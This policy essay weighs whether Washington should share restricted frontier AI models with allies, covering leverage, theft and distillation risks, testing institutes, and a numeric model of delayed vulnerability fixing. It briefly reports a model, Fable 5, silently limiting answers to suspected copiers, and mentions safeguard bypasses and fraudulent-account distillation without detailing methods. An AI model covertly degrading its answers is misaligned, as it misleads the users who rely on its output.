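Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, thinks a country with a technological lead can guard it or spread the technology until others depend on it. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), he favours spreading it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, so each unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes governments and companies towards the Chinese ones. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that even David Sacks, who defended the administration's account of the June ban, warned that restricting access could undercut Trump's strategy.

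China may not be a dependable supplier either. Jamison cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that if Europe turned to China, it would exchange one dependence for another that was deeper and harder to contest. Defence ministries are also the customers least likely to trust a Chinese model, so their realistic alternative is a national supplier or a mixture of suppliers. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't". The argument about rivals is therefore stronger for commercial markets than for armed forces.

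### Testers outside the United States

Foreign testers may find faults that American ones miss. According to Rasser, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. *AI Confusion*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, doubts that the US government has the expertise to evaluate these models alone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash involving AI.

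Testing requires deep access to models, and RUSI expects evaluators to need more as models improve. This access makes a testing institute an attractive target for spies. Companies may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to a tester that can punish them. RUSI reports they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

Sharing a model with allies for testing is still the easiest form of sharing to justify, because a few dozen vetted people can do the testing and everyone who uses the model benefits from the faults they find. This argument does not extend to giving the model to the testers' armed forces.

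### Theft and copying

In *Locked Down*, Leicht lists questions that security officials can fairly ask AI companies: whether customers could distil a model through its public interface, whether some paying user will get around the safeguards, and whether someone could steal the weights from a poorly protected data centre.

Each new user adds to these risks. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. The chance of at least one breach a year among n organisations is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 40 per cent for 50 organisations and 87 per cent for 200, which are roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing before and after its planned June expansion. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a supplier may worry about a large programme even if every member is careful.

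An intruder in a hosted account gets only the model's answers, though Just Security notes that these may still give an adversary controlled information. Ferren writes that someone had gained access to the restricted models before the June ban, which reportedly helped persuade the White House to act. CEPA mentions reports that China had gained access to Mythos. Neither Ferren nor CEPA says the access came through an ally.

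Anyone trying to copy a model also has easier ways to reach it than through an allied ministry. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. The article also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with suspected ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not restrict AI services to their subsidiaries. A rule that excludes allies by nationality would do little to stop fraudulent accounts or the supply of services to such subsidiaries.

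Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model of public release to argue that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. If rivals can find a substitute faster than defenders can, withholding delays the defenders more. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that open models have already made it impossible to keep such abilities from attackers.

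Commey's model can also support withholding. In one example, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, and after a year a public release has increased adversaries' ability by about 3.7 times as much as defenders'. Sharing with vetted allies gives far fewer people access than a public release, but a leak could have a similar effect. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when the ally already has a good alternative and the rival has none.

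### Attacks on third parties

An ally could use a model that finds software flaws to attack a neighbour, a journalist or a domestic opponent. The spyware trade is a discouraging precedent. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree to control exports of arms and dual-use goods. Some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so sellers moved to the most lenient ones. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, set up a subsidiary abroad to sell in Europe once export controls restricted it. The Atlantic Council tells this history as a warning about Chinese buyers, but it applies equally to an ally that passes hacking tools on.

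A hosted model is easier to police than spyware running on the customer's machines, because the supplier can see the prompts and stop the service. Allies may still resent being limited to defensive use, a rule that Washington does not apply to itself. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Though unequal, the rule would still protect third parties.

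### Leverage and American spending

Some officials see access as something to bargain with. According to Axios, the White House judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race. At the G7 summit in France in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access to the latest models for "trusted partners". CEPA warns that Washington could then grant or remove access at will.

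Leverage works only if the ally wants the model, cannot easily replace it and believes cooperating will secure it. Lutnick's letter had damaged that belief days earlier by barring friendly and hostile countries alike. Chicago Policy Review argues that American leverage will last only while the US lead in ability is large and allies find the terms credible. On that view, each unexplained cut-off makes the next threat less useful.

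A related complaint is that allies rely on American spending. Axios reported that Trump, in the interview where he criticised European enterprise, also faulted Britain for leaving North Sea energy unused. He did not make a full case against sharing, but one could argue that allies that can rent an American model have less reason to pay for their own power stations, data centres and research.

Allies pay to rent the models, however, and their fees help American companies fund the next ones. Britain also spends far more than the United States on testing, and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. The complaint also conflicts with the argument about leverage. If allies respond to a refusal by building their own models, as the complaint implies they should, they will depend less on Washington and have less reason to make concessions.

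### How model access differs from an arms sale

Countries that buy American weapons accept end-use terms. They agree to use the weapons only for approved purposes, such as self-defence, and not to pass them on without American consent. US officials can inspect the weapons after delivery. Buyers also need parts, training and software updates for decades, which gives Washington some continuing influence.

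That influence takes effect slowly. The United States sold Iran F-14 fighters in the 1970s and cut off spare parts after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of them flying for decades. As Chicago Policy Review puts it, a fighter is "largely fixed once delivered", whereas the provider and Washington can keep changing what a hosted model does and who may use it.

| | Fighter aircraft | Hosted model |
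|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the terms | Inspectors may learn of a breach months later | Filters can block a forbidden request as it arrives |
| Monitoring | Visits, reports and intelligence | The supplier can record every prompt, unless the contract forbids it |
| Support | The buyer can store parts and train its own mechanics | The supplier has to run the model continuously |
| Passing it on | Difficult to hide | The user cannot hand over the model but can hand over its answers |
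| After a cut-off | It flies until parts run out | It stops at once |

Sharing a hosted model is less risky for the United States than selling a fighter jet, because it can correct a mistake within hours. The ally takes a larger risk, because a cyber team may lose its main tool halfway through an investigation, whereas an air force that loses its supplier has months or years to adapt.

In NSPM-11, the Trump administration refused to accept this risk for US forces. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week after Trump signed the memorandum, his administration made Anthropic cut off allied governments. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau responded that a country that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

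### The June shutdown as a test

In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a ban on foreign users, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). An arms embargo could not have grounded a foreign air force that quickly. The ban therefore supports the claim that sharing a hosted model is reversible. But Anthropic could remove foreign users only by removing Americans too. A supplier that had checked each customer's identity in advance could have cut off a single country or organisation.

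The shutdown is poor evidence that allies are the weak point. Researchers at Amazon, an American company, had found the bypass that alarmed officials, and it was in a model already on sale to the public. Excluding allied governments from trusted access would not have prevented the bypass or its discovery.

Evidence from allies' responses to the ban is mixed. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, told colleagues that Europe could not keep relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", according to CEPA. Yet by November NATO was using OpenAI's models heavily, and no public report describes an allied force replacing an American model with a Chinese one because of the ban. Allies seem to have spread their dependence among American suppliers while planning their own alternatives, which take years to build. It is therefore too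 early to tell how much business or influence the United States will lose because of the ban.

### What a three-month wait costs

An example with numbers shows when early access matters. Suppose that a new model can find 100 serious flaws in an ally's systems that earlier models could not, and that the following also holds:

- Rivals match the model after 198 days, or six and a half months. This is the middle of Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail in cyber ability.
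- The ally takes 30 days on average to find each flaw once it has the model. This figure is a guess.
- It then takes 63 days on average to fix the flaw. This is the software industry's average repair time, which Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use in a model of AI release.
- The times vary at random around these averages, following exponential distributions, so a few flaws take much longer than the rest.

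If a is the average time to find a flaw and b the average time to fix it, the share of flaws fixed t days after the ally gets the model is

F(t) = 1 − (b·e^(−t/b) − a·e^(−t/a)) / (b − a).

An ally with immediate access has 198 days to fix flaws before rivals catch up, and fixes about 92. An ally that waits three months has 107 days and fixes about 68. The delay leaves 32 flaws open instead of 8.

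The result changes with the speed of repair:

| Average time to fix a flaw | Fixed with immediate access | Fixed after a three-month wait | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| 63 days | 92 | 68 | 24 |
| 180 days | 60 | 34 | 26 |
| 365 days | 37 | 19 | 18 |

An ally that repairs flaws quickly loses little by waiting for the model. One that takes a year per flaw loses fewer fixes than the allies in the middle of the table, but only because it would have left most of its flaws open anyway. If an ally's engineers already have more known flaws than they can fix in 198 days and work through them in order, waiting loses no fixes, because they would not reach the new flaws in time no matter when the model arrived.

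The size of the loss also depends heavily on how soon rivals catch up, although the ally's capacity for repairs determines whether there is any loss. With the 63-day repair time, waiting means 58 fewer fixes if rivals need four months to catch up (the low end of AISI's estimate), 30 fewer if they need six, and 20 fewer if they need seven.

In the formula, a delay in finding a flaw does as much harm as an equal delay in fixing it. In practice, an AI model may speed up finding flaws more easily than fixing them, since an engineer still has to test each patch and install it on equipment in use. Landolt and colleagues found that, in their model, the speed of writing and testing patches had the greatest effect on how often attacks succeeded.

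Commey offers another way to check the estimate, which treats the time rivals take to find a substitute as random too. If no public release is scheduled, the chance that a defender finishes before rivals get a substitute is μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the rate at which the defender deploys protection and λ is the rate at which rivals find a substitute. If deploying protection takes 93 days on average and finding a substitute takes 198, the chance is 68 per cent with immediate access and 43 per cent after a three-month wait. This 25-point loss is close to the 24 fixes in the first calculation.

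The example probably overstates the loss for software that many countries share. Landolt and colleagues recount that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release of the model. Allies receive such fixes through ordinary updates, even without access to the model. If half of the 100 flaws were in products that others had already repaired, the ally would lose about 12 fixes from a three-month wait instead of 24. It would have to install the updates promptly, because a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was.

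Landolt and colleagues also estimate that defenders should have a model like Mythos Preview to themselves for about 168 days. In their analysis, this lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under an immediate public release. Giving the same model to attackers and defenders at once left the defenders little better off than they had been with much weaker models. These figures are rough, because the estimates of what each model can do came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. But the results still support early access for vetted allies over both public release and a complete ban. An ally that waited three months for access would miss more than half of the 168 days.

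By contrast, an 18-day delay like the one in June leads to only about three fewer fixes under the example's main assumptions. The ban probably harmed allies more by making them unsure whether they could rely on the next model than by reducing their repair time.

### Designs between full access and none

**Defensive versions** are already in use, but they also refuse some useful work. Hidden restrictions make this problem worse. Ferren reports that Anthropic apologised on 11 June because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. Ferren argues that allies will not adopt a model that its developer can weaken without telling them. A defensive version should at least notify users when it is withholding an answer.

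**Tiers of trust** let a supplier match access to risk. Companies have tried them, but governments have not agreed on any. OpenAI wants stronger vetting and monitoring for more capable models, and keeps the power to move users down a tier or remove them. RUSI finds reasonable arguments for tiers but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how someone placed in the wrong tier can appeal. Those questions became more pressing in July, when the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

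Chicago Policy Review proposes an agreement that would set out what determines allies' level of access, when Washington may restrict it, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would meet common security standards, report incidents and limit onward transfer. Washington has published no such agreement, but allies already know how to negotiate similar conditions in the end-use terms of arms sales.

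**Joint testing** has a partial precedent in the British institute's voluntary arrangements with American companies. Rasser proposes building on an existing network of ten governments that work on AI measurement. The governments would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and much later align their export controls. Companies could then avoid repeating the same evaluation in every country. The White House moved away from this kind of cooperation in September, when it asked for American tests to come before British ones. If both countries tested at the same time, Britain would not have to wait, and each government could still keep its most sensitive findings secret.

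The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* recommends **hosting models on allied soil** "where appropriate" as part of a trusted-partner scheme. This can keep an ally's prompts in the country, but if an American company runs the data centre, access still depends on Washington. Moving the servers to Berlin would not have avoided the June ban. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. However, a ban could end before the court rules.

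An ally that runs the model itself can keep using it after a cut-off, but it also holds a copy of the weights, which is what American officials most fear losing. Germany's plans for disconnected clouds suggest that this arrangement is practical for business software, though there is no public example with a closed frontier model.

**Agreed notice before withdrawal** has not been tried. Rasser proposes a range of responses that would make sudden bans rarer. A narrow bypass might require only a patch and closer monitoring, while an acute threat would trigger a 72-hour review and a temporary order, with written findings within 30 days. One objection to notice is that a spy using a stolen account would get it too, but an agreement could let the supplier close a compromised account at once while other users kept their access for a fixed period. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it gave its staff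 180 days to remove it, which gives some indication of how long an allied military would need.
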